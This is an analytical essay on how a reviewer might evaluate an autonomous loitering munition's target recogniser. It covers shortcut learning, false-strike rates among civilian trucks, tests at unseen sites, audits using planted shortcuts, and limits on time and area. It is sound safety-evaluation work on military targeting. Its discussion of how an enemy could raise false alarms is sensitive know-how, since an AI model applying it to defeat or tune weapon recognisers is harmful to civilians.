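Suppose a company offers an army a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its recogniser was trained to detect one type of truck-mounted rocket launcher, using images of three captured launchers and many civilian trucks at four sites. The launchers usually had tarpaulins over them, and the network has learned to use the tarpaulin as a cue, though nobody knows this.

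The army wants to use the weapon in an area with 20 launchers and 2,000 civilian trucks. The recogniser detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the trucks, so it flags 19 launchers and 10 trucks. Its accuracy there is about 99.5%, but about a third of the weapon's strikes would hit civilian trucks.

The shortcut makes this worse. Suppose only 100 of the 2,000 trucks have tarpaulins, and all ten errors come from that group. The recogniser then flags 10% of covered trucks and none of the uncovered ones. If every driver covers his load at harvest time, it will flag 200 trucks, and about 91% of its strikes will hit civilians. The reviewer should ask for the number of false alarms per civilian vehicle, broken down by condition, as well as the overall accuracy.

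The company could run background-only and object-only controls, which take two extra training runs per setting. Shaya recommends reporting both scores and the size of the mask next to any accuracy figure. A high background-only score would show that the label can be predicted from the ground at the four sites. The reviewer could then ask the company to put launchers and trucks on each other's backgrounds and test the actual recogniser on those images.

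These controls would miss the tarpaulin shortcut, because the tarpaulin covers the vehicle and stays in the object-only images. A good object-only score also does not guarantee good results in new scenes, as Shaya's tests showed.

**Tests at unseen sites.** The reviewer could have the army test the weapon at places the company has never used, with plenty of civilian trucks. If she picks k sites at random from the places where the army might fight, and the recogniser passes at all of them, then with 95% confidence the share of sites where it would fail is at most

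q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Sites tested, all passed | Share of sites where it might still fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

More pictures at each site would not change these figures. An army that can test at only five sites cannot by this method alone rule out failure at nearly half of the others. It also cannot sample at random from enemy territory, so the true uncertainty is larger.

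A test at new sites would reveal the tarpaulin problem without anyone having suspected it, if enough civilian trucks there had tarpaulins. To make finding such problems more likely, the reviewer could appoint an opposing team to cover, repaint, hide and imitate the launchers, though the team may not think of everything the enemy will try. Any dent or coat of paint that the three captured launchers share would also go with them to every site, so changing sites would not reveal whether the classifier relies on it.

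The reviewer should test the exact version the army will use. Shaya's ConvNeXt performed better on new scenes than the radar foundation model SARATR-X, whereas the creators of the dataset Shaya used had found the reverse. Good results from one network are therefore weak evidence about another of the same design.

In an **explanation audit**, auditors could study heatmaps, internal features and edited images to find out what the recogniser uses. This is the demand most likely to reveal that the recogniser relies on the tarpaulin if no civilian truck in the tests has one. People recognise a tarpaulin easily and know that farmers use them, but auditors would be less likely to notice a trace of the camera that photographed the launchers.

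A clean report is hard to interpret unless the reviewer knows how often the auditors miss things. She could measure this by giving them a set of networks, some with shortcuts that she has had planted and some without. Suppose they find 40% of the planted shortcuts and wrongly report one in 10% of the clean networks. If she thought there was an even chance that the recogniser had a serious shortcut, a clean report should lower her estimate only to

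(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

A report that names a shortcut should raise the probability that the classifier relies on one to 80%, and the company can then test this by adding and removing tarpaulins. Such an audit provides much stronger grounds for rejecting a weapon than for approving one. Planted shortcuts may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make a report that finds no shortcut even weaker evidence for approval.

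The reviewer could limit approval to places without civilian vehicles. Then the recogniser cannot strike a civilian truck, even if it relies on a shortcut that nobody has found. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use today already operate where civilians are absent or excluded, and a person supervises almost all of them. A reviewer can therefore learn little from their safety record about how they would perform among civilian traffic.

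Trucks may still drive into the area after the commander activates the weapon. If r covered trucks enter per hour, the weapon stays active for T hours, and it wrongly flags a share f of them, the expected number of wrong strikes is at most r × T × f. With four trucks an hour and f = 10%, that is at most 2.4 for a six-hour flight and 0.1 for a 15-minute flight. Both the ICRC and the UN draft call for limits on duration, area and the number of strikes. The reviewer can set such limits without understanding the network, but she needs a cautious estimate of f. The enemy can raise f by using the same covers on launchers and civilian trucks.

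She could also forbid the weapon to act on images unlike those in its training data. For radar, Shaya proposes comparing the angle of each new image with the angles in the training library and referring the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A munition without a link to an analyst would have to be barred from firing on such images. When a vehicle type had no training images at the test angle but most other types did, accuracy on that type was 68.6% with a gap of 15° and 28.7% with a gap of 30°.

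The rule has to check the gap for every vehicle type the recogniser could output, because a network often mistakes a poorly covered type for a well-covered one. The rule works only for conditions that the weapon records, such as the angle. It also doesn't protect a civilian truck whose model the company left out of the library, because the library has no entry to compare it with.
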